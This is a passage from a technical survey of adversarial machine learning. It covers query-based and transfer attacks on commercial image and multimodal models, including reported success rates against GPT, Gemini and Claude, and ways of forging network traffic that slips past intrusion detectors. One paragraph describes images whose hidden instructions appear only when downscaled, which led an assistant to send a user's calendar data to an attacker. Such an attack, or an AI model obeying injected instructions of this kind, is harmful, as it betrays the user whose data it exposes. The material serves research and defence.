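The measurement may partly reflect the vulnerability it is meant to explain. Noise needs only a slight adjustment before a fragile network classifies it as a cat, so the resulting samples stay nearly as varied as the original noise. For a robust network, the noise needs larger adjustments, which could make the samples less varied whatever the reason for the network's robustness.

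*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using sets of images whose number of dimensions can be controlled. It reports that dimension affects both targeted and untargeted attacks. But dimension can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on the rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues were harder to fool than those trained on the originals, even though both sets of images had the same number of pixels.

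Too little training data is another possible cause, because a model trained on few examples may learn coincidences. The relabelling experiment is evidence against this explanation for the perturbations it tested, since a coincidence in the training images would not have helped the model classify unseen test images. The experiment does not show whether a robust classifier needs more data than an accurate one. More data from the same source would also do little to stop a model from relying on a regularity found throughout that data.

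### What robustness costs in accuracy

In the example with two measurements, a defender can drop the second one. This raises accuracy under attack from 8% to about 79%, but lowers clean accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem, with two bell-shaped clusters of data, and showed that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The most accurate classifier measures a change in each direction relative to how much the data vary along it, so a change of 0.2 counts as four standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.05, while the attacker's budget limits changes equally in all directions.

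The trade-off between accuracy and robustness does not always occur. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a data set on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust. Whether the trade-off occurs for a given image collection or set of sensor readings has to be measured.

### Features that share space inside the network

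Since 2025, several researchers have looked for a mechanism inside the network. Many of them think of a network's internal activity as a list of numbers in which each feature has its own direction. A list of 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but a network can store far more than 20 features if it lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

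aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up, much as the small changes to a linear detector's inputs did.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, which makes networks harder to attack, reduced the overlap. For ResNet18, a real image classifier,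 they had only indirect evidence. A tool that splits a network's activity into separate features worked better on robust versions of the network, as expected if those versions had less superposition. They could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness changed as a result.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. In their small classifiers, they could calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps between features, and PGD found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). When they gave every category its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

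Correlations between features in the training data could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features were strongly correlated, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. This fits well with the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn the same fragile patterns, because both explanations trace transferability to the data.

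The evidence from realistic networks is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues made image classifiers pass everything through a narrow layer just before the output, then compared the overlaps in that layer with the effects of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so something other than overlap in that layer must have caused much of their effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the test covers only the final layer and measures a correlation.

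Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with non-robust features. He trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, and adversarial training made them discard exactly the faint ones. With fewer features to store, the networks overlapped them less. The experiment has limitations: he made the features non-robust by making them faint, the networks reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them, and he tested only settings in which adversarial training was already known to discard more features.

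### The regularity comes before the attack

Jo and Bengio's networks learned surface regularities from photographs that no attacker had altered. Vähäkainu and colleagues instead present such learning as a possible effect of an attack. In the abstract of their 2020 article on smart buildings, they write that an adversarial attack can keep a model from learning high-level representations, and that "instead, the ML-model learns superficial dataset regularity".

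An evasion attack comes after training, so it can't create the superficial regularity it exposes. The model learned that regularity from ordinary data, and blocking every attack would leave the model just as dependent on it. For example, a heating model that had learned to rely on the calendar would still fail in an unusually cold October.

Altered inputs change what a model learns only if they enter its training data. In adversarial training, defenders add them to change which features the model learns. An attacker can add them through the slow falsification that Vähäkainu and colleagues describe, if the operator retrains the heating model on the building's own records. For example, the attacker could raise the reported room temperatures a little each week. The current model would then forecast too little heat because the building seems warm, and the next model would learn from the false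 temperatures.

The labels may also be wrong. The building received little heat because the forecast was low, so if the operator uses actual consumption to measure how much heat it needed, the labels will be too low. The new model could then keep underestimating demand after the attacker has stopped. This scenario is hypothetical, but the attacker would need only patience and access to the readings.

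### Shortcuts in intrusion-detection data

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a pattern that works in its data set but fails elsewhere. For example, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that image networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape, and that a stronger preference for shape made them more robust. Texture is visible over large areas, so reliance on texture explains failures on unusual pictures better than it explains failures caused by tiny perturbations.

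Network traffic can contain much cruder shortcuts, because researchers often record it on a test network where a few machines play the attacker. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) examined a dataset of 3.6 million flows, which are summaries of connections between two machines. Excluding man-in-the-middle attacks, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. The dataset's creators had also run each type of attack in its own time window, so the time of a flow was a strong clue to its label.

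Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model with different sets of inputs and tested them on recording sessions held out of training. "Behaviour" here means features such as traffic volumes, packet sizes and durations. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for normal traffic and for attacks, in per cent. LightGBM and random forest both combine many decision trees.

| Inputs (Roy and Minu) | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
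|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, protocol details, ports, addresses | 88.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| The same without addresses | 88.1 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Behaviour only | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 90.6 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.3 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 90.6 |

Timestamps made the tree-based models look almost perfect, because a decision tree can pick out an attack session just by checking whether a flow began between two particular times. The linear model's score didn't change, because it can only rate later times as more or less suspicious than earlier ones. The neural network got worse, and its results varied widely between splits of the data.

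Removing the addresses made almost no difference, even though one machine had sent nearly all the attacks. The models either didn't depend on the addresses or got the same information from other features. Scores rose by about four points when Roy and Minu also removed ports and protocol details, and they take this as a sign that the models had overfitted to the test network. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because most of these scores varied by 6 to 8 points over the three splits.

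Some of the discarded inputs may also have been legitimate clues. In DNS beaconing, an infected device quietly contacts its controller through look-ups of internet names. LightGBM caught 28% of this traffic with all the inputs, but none with the behavioural inputs alone. A port number can identify a flow as a DNS look-up, which is relevant on any network.

Many researchers also shuffle all the flows before splitting them, so flows from one recording session end up in both training and test data. When Roy and Minu did this, the share of attacks LightGBM detected rose by up to 14 percentage points.

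These problems affect more than one collection. Roy and Minu cite Daniel Arp and colleagues, who listed spurious correlations among the common pitfalls of machine learning in security. They also cite audits by Engelen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, which found that the labels in older collections sometimes depended on the attacker's address or the time of recording. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes the same weakness in classifiers of encrypted traffic, where an optional timestamp field may identify a mobile app in only one data set, and an address that is informative on a fixed network becomes unreliable when addresses change. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) says that most collections probably contain such artefacts and warns against merging them. If the normal traffic came from one laboratory and the attacks from another, a model could score well by telling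 the laboratories apart.

An attacker does not need gradients to evade a detector that relies on superficial regularities. Attacking on a different day or from a different machine may be enough.

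## Attacks on cloud models through their query interface

A cloud service keeps its model's parameters on its own machines, so a customer can't compute the gradients that FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack need. The customer can still submit images and read the responses. Some services return only a label, others add confidence scores for the most likely labels, and newer ones describe the image in a sentence. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) divides the attacks into three types. An attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it also fooling the cloud model, estimate the gradients from changes in the confidence scores, or locate the boundary between categories from labels alone.

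### Training a surrogate on the service's answers

The first demonstration against commercial services came from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They opened an account with MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers, and uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits. MetaMind's system returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy and told them nothing about its architecture. They then attacked it using only the labels it gave:

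1. They collected a few digits that MetaMind had never received. One set had 150 MNIST test images, and the other had 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. They asked the service to label each digit and trained a surrogate on the answers.
3. From each input x they made a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)), where F is the surrogate's output for the label the service had given and λ is 0.1.
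4. They had the service label the new inputs, retrained the surrogate on the larger set, and repeated the process for six rounds.
5. They computed perturbations on the surrogate with FGSM and sent the altered digits to the service.

The third step chooses queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest, because labels there reveal the most about the decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

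The surrogates had accuracies of only 81.2% and 67.0%. Even so, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered using the first surrogate and 78.72% of those altered using the second. Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using linear classifiers as surrogates and 800 queries for each. The error rates were 96.19% for Amazon's model and 88.94% for Google's.

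These models were easier targets than the term "commercial services" suggests. Papernot and colleagues had trained all three themselves, on digits, and a perturbation of 0.3 is plainly visible. The Amazon and Google models also misread about 8% of ordinary digits, and the published rates don't exclude these errors. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in the earlier test was trained on the customer's own data. The paper instead attacks Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own large collection and sold ready to use.

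Training a surrogate this way is a form of model extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a copy's fidelity as how closely it matches the target. In a similar measurement on their own models, Papernot and colleagues found that their best neural-network surrogates gave the same label as the target for about 89% of test digits when the target was a neural network or a linear classifier, but for only 63% when it was a decision tree.

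The number of queries grows quickly, because each round doubles the number of inputs. Ten rounds starting from 100 inputs would take 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues let the set double for three rounds and then generated new inputs from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round, so ten rounds take 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries. Once the copy is finished, attacking it takes no further queries.

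### Why perturbations transfer

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) distinguishes transfer between models of the same type from transfer between models of different types. Transfer between different types also works well. After 800 queries, perturbations from a neural-network surrogate fooled Amazon's model, a linear classifier, 87% of the time.

A linear approximation shows what the surrogate has to get right. Suppose the target's score has slopes w₁ to wₙ near the input, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that the surrogate indicates. If the surrogate has the correct sign for a share p of the slopes, weighted by their size, the score shifts by

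ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) · (2p − 1).

For the linear detector described earlier, the absolute slopes add up to 20, and the attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.8. With a budget of 0.05, the score falls by 1.0 if the surrogate gives the correct sign for every slope. With 95% of the signs correct, it falls by 0.9, which is still enough. With 75% correct, it falls by only 0.5, and the attacker needs a budget above 0.08. With 50% correct, which is no better than guessing, the score does not fall.

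The surrogate's gradients matter more than its accuracy. Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the target's. In a test on traffic signs, perturbations from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy. They also concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect, which seems to understate its importance. Across nine architectures, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% and was highest for the architecture identical to the target's.

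Separately trained models probably have similar slopes because they learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, as experiments by Ilyas and colleagues and by Stevinson and colleagues suggest.

This also explains why hiding the target's slopes gives little protection. Defensive distillation flattens them, which stopped FGSM when Papernot and colleagues applied it directly to a distilled model, but perturbations computed from a surrogate's usable slopes still transferred. Adversarial training worked better. When the target had trained on perturbations of up to 0.3, only 1.3% of the surrogate's perturbations of that size fooled it.

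### Transfer to models that describe pictures

Lee and colleagues name two drawbacks of transfer attacks: the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's, and building a surrogate for a complicated model takes a lot of computation. For commercial models that accept images and text, attackers can now avoid much of this work by downloading public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The attacker starts with a photograph xₛ and a picture xₜ of something else, and looks for an image x that the encoders represent much as they represent xₜ:

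minimise Σ Wⱼ · distance(fⱼ(x), fⱼ(xₜ)), subject to ‖x − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Each fⱼ is a surrogate encoder and Wⱼ is its weight. The attacker sends no queries at all until the image is finished.

Two studies from May 2026 tested this on commercial models, each with 1,000 pairs of images and a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. The commercial model described both the altered image and the target image, a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0.5 counted as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 44.5% on GPT-5.4, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported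 rates between 60.8% on GPT-5.4 and 92.5% on the older GPT-4o. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, but the results can't be due to chance, since several earlier attacks scored 0% or 1% by the same method.

Success depends heavily on using several surrogates. When Yuan and colleagues used one surrogate encoder instead of three, success rates dropped to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini and 23% on Claude. A perturbation that works on several encoders probably relies more on patterns those encoders share. Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to layers within the networks, choosing those whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the combined gradient of all the surrogates. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, leaving out this selection cut the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%.

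Yuan and colleagues also argue that the parts of a gradient specific to one surrogate lie mostly in fine detail, so they filter that detail out before each step. The evidence is mixed, since removing the filter lowered the success rate by about 4 to 6 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and Claude but raised it by 2 points on Gemini.

Letting the commercial models reason before they answered hardly helped. With reasoning, the rate was 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and 74.0% on Claude. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the mistake happens when the model first encodes the picture, so the reasoning starts from false evidence.

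Wang and colleagues needed about 109 seconds of computing per image. An attacker can avoid repeating that computation for each image by reusing a perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that steers many images toward one target, and reports success rates on unseen images that exceed those of the strongest earlier method of this type by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0.

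### Searching with confidence scores

An attacker without a good surrogate can estimate the slopes from the service's answers. If p(x) is the confidence score for some label, the slope for input value i is approximately

[p(x with xᵢ raised by h) − p(x)] / h.

Measuring the gradient this way takes one query for the original input and one for each input value. The heating model's output is already a number that changes gradually, so if the model had only a dozen inputs, 13 queries would be enough to measure every slope. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so measuring the gradient once would take 150,529 queries.

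Practical attacks on images therefore use rough estimates. SimBA changes one pixel value at a time and keeps each change that moves the score towards the attacker's goal. SimBA-DCT does the same with wave patterns, and the Square Attack adds coloured squares at random positions. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares these three with its own method, ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE measures how steeply the score changes at a sample of pixels, blurs the results across neighbouring pixels, adjusts the image accordingly, and keeps the new image only if the score has improved. It uses a local surrogate model to choose which parts of the picture to sample first.

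Panebianco and colleagues tested the ECLIPSE attack on a standard image network that they ran themselves, trying to make it classify cats as dogs. The attack needed a median of 8,125 queries per image, compared with 12,870 without the blurring and 9,880 without the surrogate model.

They also checked whether the altered images would be useful outside the laboratory. They compressed the images as JPEGs, as websites commonly do to uploads, and counted an image as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of its confidence score for "dog". In a separate test, which used a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.1, they asked 127 people to judge how altered the images looked.

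| Attack (Panebianco and colleagues) | Survived compression | Lost less than 0.3 | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% | 82.3% |

The 89% success rate after compression given in the paper's conclusion is too high. ECLIPSE stops searching once the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an image whose score then drops by 0.29 may no longer count as a dog. The stricter measure suggests that routine compression defeats most of these attacks. An attacker might get around this by compressing every trial image before sending it, so that the search keeps only changes that survive compression.

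A service can limit the information an attacker gets from queries. Rounding the scores or adding noise to them makes a search based on those scores harder, and returning only labels prevents it.

### Searching with labels alone

If the attacker will accept any wrong label, each answer reveals only whether the label is still correct. That is enough to measure the distance to the category boundary. Let d be a pattern with an entry of +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and define

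g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which C(x + r · d) ≠ y.

Because every entry is +1 or −1, r is also the L∞ size of the perturbation. Each query halves the range in which the boundary can lie, so eight queries locate it to within 1/256 of the brightness range. The attacker then looks for a pattern with a smaller g.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods, RayS and ADBA. RayS flips the signs of the perturbation in one half of the image and keeps the flip if it brings the decision boundary closer. It then does the same with the other half, followed by quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. ADBA saves queries by trying two flips at the current distance. If only one still fools the model, ADBA keeps it without measuring the new distance to the boundary. Both methods gradually approach the sign pattern of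 the gradient, which FGSM would use. They don't need to match it fully, because earlier work cited in the paper found that the correct signs for the largest 20–30% of the gradient's components are enough to fool common image models more than 70% of the time.

RayS and ADBA begin by brightening every pixel equally. Without querying the model, Liu and colleagues' method instead builds its first pattern from the frequencies in the photograph, favouring those to which image models tend to be sensitive. On a standard network, the decision boundary was on average 0.078 away in this starting direction, compared with 0.354 in ADBA's. When changes of up to 0.1 are allowed, the attack has therefore often succeeded before the search begins.

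They tested the method on four commercial image-labelling services, using photographs from ImageNet. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The new method has two variants, and these figures are for the one that adapts its settings to each image.

| Service (Liu and colleagues) | ADBA, budget 0.05 | New method, budget 0.05 | ADBA, budget 0.1 | New method, budget 0.1 |
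|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 99% (70) | 100% (16) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 68% (26) | 100% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 56% (35) | 97% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 80% (27) | 99% (16) |

Twenty queries is very few. Lee and colleagues write that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands, and ECLIPSE needed thousands even with confidence scores. Much of the difference arises because ECLIPSE had to produce one particular wrong label, while Liu and colleagues accepted any wrong label. Any wrong label is especially easy to get from a labelling service, where many labels overlap and a change from "dog" to "puppy" might count. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label, are harder and that their starting pattern may be of limited help with them.

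The new method succeeded almost every time within 1,000 queries on ordinary ImageNet networks, but only about half the time on adversarially trained ones.

An intruder would have to walk up to the door 20 times to make even 20 queries to the office building's entry camera, and the targeted attack the intruder needs would probably take far more. A transfer attack would suit the intruder better, because all the trial and error happens at home. Queries to a cloud service are easy to send, but they closely resemble one another, and an operator can look for that similarity.

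### Images that change when the service shrinks them

Compression tends to destroy perturbations, but resizing can help attackers. Most image models accept only one size of picture, so the service shrinks larger uploads first. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, reduces an image from 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel in every 16 and discarding the rest. An attacker can hide a second picture in the pixels that the service will keep. A person looking at the full-size image mostly sees the other pixels, while the model receives only the hidden picture.

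Bilinear scaling, which blends neighbouring pixels, can have the same weakness. In its basic form it computes each new pixel from four original ones, so at this reduction it still ignores three quarters of the image. Averaging all 16 pixels makes the attack much harder, because any hidden picture strong enough to dominate the average would also be visible at full size.

Qixue Xiao and colleagues described this attack in 2019 in *Seeing is Not Believing* and used it against cloud image services from Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, even though an attacker can't see which scaling method and image size these services use. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that it also works on assistants that accept images and text, including several of Google's Gemini products. Their images looked harmless at full size, but shrinking them revealed written instructions. In one demonstration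 the assistant followed the instructions and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker.

An attacker who exploits image scaling doesn't need gradients, a surrogate or any knowledge of the model. The model may correctly read the reduced image it receives, so making it more robust to small perturbations would not help. The service could use a scaling method that takes every pixel into account, or show users the reduced image before the model acts on it.

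## Altered network traffic and sensor readings

An attacker can save a perturbed photograph and upload it, because any grid of valid pixel values is a picture. Perturbations are harder to apply to network traffic because the attacker sends packets but does not directly edit the summary figures that an intrusion detector classifies. A separate program, the flow exporter, calculates those figures from the packets. A perturbation computed on the figures is therefore useful only if some real sequence of packets would produce the altered values, and often none would.

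### What a sender can change

Debicha and colleagues sort 13 common flow features by how much control the sender has over them:

- The sender directly controls the duration of the flow and the number of packets and bytes it sends.
- Five features follow from others: total packets, total bytes, and packets per second overall and in each direction.
- The sender cannot change the packets and bytes that come back, the protocol or the two port numbers.

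A sender can lengthen a flow by waiting between packets, raise the packet count by sending another packet, and raise the byte count by padding packets. Suppose a malicious flow lasts 2 seconds, with 10 packets of 500 bytes out and 8 packets of 500 bytes back. The table shows two changes the sender could make and one set of figures that no traffic could produce.

| Feature | Original | 20 bytes of padding per packet | Padded and slowed | Each figure moved separately |
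|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Packets sent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Packets received | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bytes sent | 5,000 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Bytes received | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total packets | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17.5 |
| Total bytes | 9,000 | 9,200 | 9,200 | 8,900 |
| Packets per second | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Bytes per second | 4,500 | 4,600 | 3,680 | 4,500 |

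Padding adds bytes but no packets, so the packet rate stays at 9 while the byte rate must rise from 4,500 to 4,600. A record that lists 5,200 bytes sent and a byte rate of 4,500 is therefore inconsistent. Slowing the flow changes every rate, including the reply rate, even though the sender does not control the number of replies.

The last column shows the kind of result that FGSM or PGD produces when it changes each figure independently, as it would the pixels of an image. It includes 10.4 packets, but packet counts must be whole numbers. The total is lower than the sum of its parts, and the rate is listed as 9.3 packets per second, although 17.5 packets in 2.1 seconds is 8.3 per second. A defender could reject this record with simple arithmetic, without machine learning.

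The three groups are somewhat simplified. An extra packet often draws an acknowledgement from the other machine, so the number of packets received may rise too. A sender can also normally choose its own source port. Even a consistent record can describe an attack that no longer works; for example, a flood is half as intense if the same packets take twice as long to arrive.

### How many computed examples break the rules

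Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard attacks produce impossible records. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, a long-established collection of labelled connections, and used seven attacks to alter the malicious ones. They discarded every altered record that broke certain rules. Each record had to have exactly one protocol, a service and status flag possible under that protocol, and a value of 0 or 1 for each yes-or-no feature. A TCP connection, for example, could carry SSH but not a service that runs only over UDP.

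Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD were poorly suited to network traffic because they change every feature. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced the lowest share of invalid records, probably because it keeps its changes small. Grini and colleagues considered the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) the most practical of the seven attacks because it changes only the few features that most affect the output.

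Enforcing the rules cut severity, the paper's measure of the harm an attack does to the classifier, by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks. The altered records were also tried on other models, and the table gives severity in per cent before and after filtering for some of these. A support vector machine separates the categories with the widest possible margin, a nearest-neighbour model copies the labels of the most similar training records, and a convolutional network is a type of neural network common in image recognition.

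| Target model (Grini and colleagues) | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.8 → 1.7 | 35.8 → 25.6 | 36.3 → 25.6 |
| Random forest | 48.0 → 4.3 | 39.2 → 31.4 | 41.6 → 4.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.4 → 0.9 | 35.3 → 25.8 | 35.4 → 44.1 |
| Convolutional network | 54.4 → 0.2 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 23.8 → 10.0 |

PGD almost stopped working, while the Carlini-Wagner attack kept most of its effect on three of these four models. JSMA did more harm to the nearest-neighbour model after filtering than before.

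The choice of surrogate also mattered. When Grini and colleagues computed the perturbations on a convolutional network instead of the simpler one, four of the attacks produced no valid records. They take this as a sign that complex models are more robust under realistic rules. But convolutional networks were designed for neighbouring pixels, so the result could equally mean that their gradients are meaningless when the input is a row of unrelated figures.

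The rules check protocols and yes-or-no features but not sums or rates, so a record whose bytes don't add up could pass, and the true share of impossible records may be higher. However, the filter only discards records, whereas an attacker who knew the rules would leave the protocol columns alone from the start and search among the features that can vary. The experiment therefore shows that attacks designed for images are poor tools for forging traffic, but it doesn't show that the detectors are safe.

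Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues, whose form of protocol rule Grini and colleagues borrowed, did build such rules into the search. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sheatsley's team found that network constraints did not make detectors significantly more robust. However, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, found it unclear how the team's method enforces the constraints and validates the results.

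Researchers still publish results without any such check. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared three models on 1.2 million flows from an IoT network. A random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% on clean data to about 27% after a change of 0.01 standard deviations per feature. A convolutional network's accuracy was still 95.5% after the same change. Raj and colleagues conclude that the model with the best clean accuracy can be the worst choice, and recommend convolutional networks.

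The 30 features included the flow's time and a numeric version of its identifier. If a million flows are numbered in sequence, a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation moves the identifier about 2,900 places, so the altered row identifies a different flow. Many traffic features are also exactly zero for most flows, and a decision tree can split just above zero, so a tiny shift that no real flow would show could send the record down the wrong branch. This might explain part of the forest's sharp drop in performance. If so, rounding the inputs to possible values would recover some of the loss.

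In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked two models that classify a row by reading it alongside labelled example rows, as well as XGBoost, a conventional model that combines decision trees. They let the attack change every feature, and they caution that the results do not show that anyone could send traffic matching the altered rows.

The experiments also included a control that most studies leave out: random noise with the same budget. With a budget of half a standard deviation, the attack changed XGBoost's answer on 64.7% of rows from N-BaIoT, a collection of botnet traffic, but noise alone changed 26.1%. For one of the other models on a different collection, the attack and noise differed by only 0.6 percentage points at that budget, so the attack's high success rate there was due to the model's fragility even to random changes.

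### Attacks that respect the constraints

Debicha and colleagues designed their attack around the three features that a sender controls. The attacker records traffic on a similar network, trains a surrogate detector on it, and calculates the average value M of each feature over the normal flows. The attack then moves a malicious flow x towards that average:

x′(f) = Π(x(f) + c · t · (M(f) − x(f))).

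Here f is duration, packets sent or bytes sent, c is a small constant, t counts the attempts and Π moves the result back into the range of possible values. If the flow lasts 2 seconds, normal flows average 6 seconds and c is 0.05, the first attempt lengthens the flow to 2.2 seconds and the second to 2.4. In each round the attack tries all seven combinations of the three features, starting with one feature at a time. It stops when the surrogate labels the flow normal or after ten rounds. The attack needs no gradients, so it works on decision trees, and it sends no queries to the real detector.

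The attack was tested on two IoT traffic datasets, Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT, with four types of surrogate model for the attacker and four types of detection model for the defender. XGBoost's detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For backdoor traffic, every model's detection rate fell from over 90% to under 10%. Averaged over the four surrogates, detection rates under attack ranged from 49% to 64%, depending on the defender's model. Many flows needed only one round of the attack to evade detection, and changing the duration alone was often enough. The average change in duration was at most 1.17 seconds.

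So a consistent record can fool these detectors, and an outsider could plausibly make the changes. But the reported experiments altered flow records, and the paper describes no test in which the altered attacks reached their targets and did damage. Adding a second is also a large change for some flows. A burst of packets that normally takes a tenth of a second would take eleven times as long.

As a defence, Debicha and colleagues put 13 small detectors in front of the main one. Each checks a single feature for tampering, and a weighted vote combines their results. This raised the average detection rates to between 63% and 74%, with a delay about 2.3 times that of a single classifier. The improvement is modest considering that the small detectors had been trained on flows altered by the same attack used in the test. With another way of combining the votes, the detection rate for one pairing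 of models fell from 50% to 39%. A detector that checks only one feature can't detect that two features are inconsistent, which is the most obvious sign of a forged record.

Kumar and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker for NetDiffuser, which uses the data to choose which features to alter. It measures the correlation r between every pair of features, converts it to a distance √(2(1 − r)), and groups the features that lie close together. It alters only the features left outside the groups, on the assumption that they can change without affecting the rest. This gave between 16 and 30 features to alter, depending on the dataset.

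To make the altered flows look natural, they used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. They added noise to a real flow and had the model remove it. After each step, they slightly changed the chosen features with FGSM, PGD or a similar attack, so that the next step could correct anything unrealistic.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a small neural network against FGSM alone and against FGSM used as part of NetDiffuser. "Filtered" means that MANDA, a program that looks for altered flows, first removed the flows it flagged as suspicious.

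| Data set (Kumar and colleagues) | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, filtered | NetDiffuser | NetDiffuser, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 89.1 | 16.4 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 46.8 |
| CICIDS2017 | 95.3 | 5.6 | 71.0 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 99.8 | 1.3 | 84.2 | 94.9 | 82.8 |

NetDiffuser has an advantage over plain FGSM only when a filter is in place; without one, it does far less harm. On UNSW-NB15 the filter lowered accuracy, presumably because it removed many flows that the network had classified correctly. On the other two collections the difference is about one percentage point. The largest reported advantage, an attack success rate 29.93 points higher than that of the plain attacks, comes from a deeper network on CICDDoS2019, where the filter had stopped nearly all the plain FGSM flows. Kumar and colleagues define success as the share of accuracy lost after filtering, which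 counts normal flows mistaken for attacks as well as attacks that go undetected.

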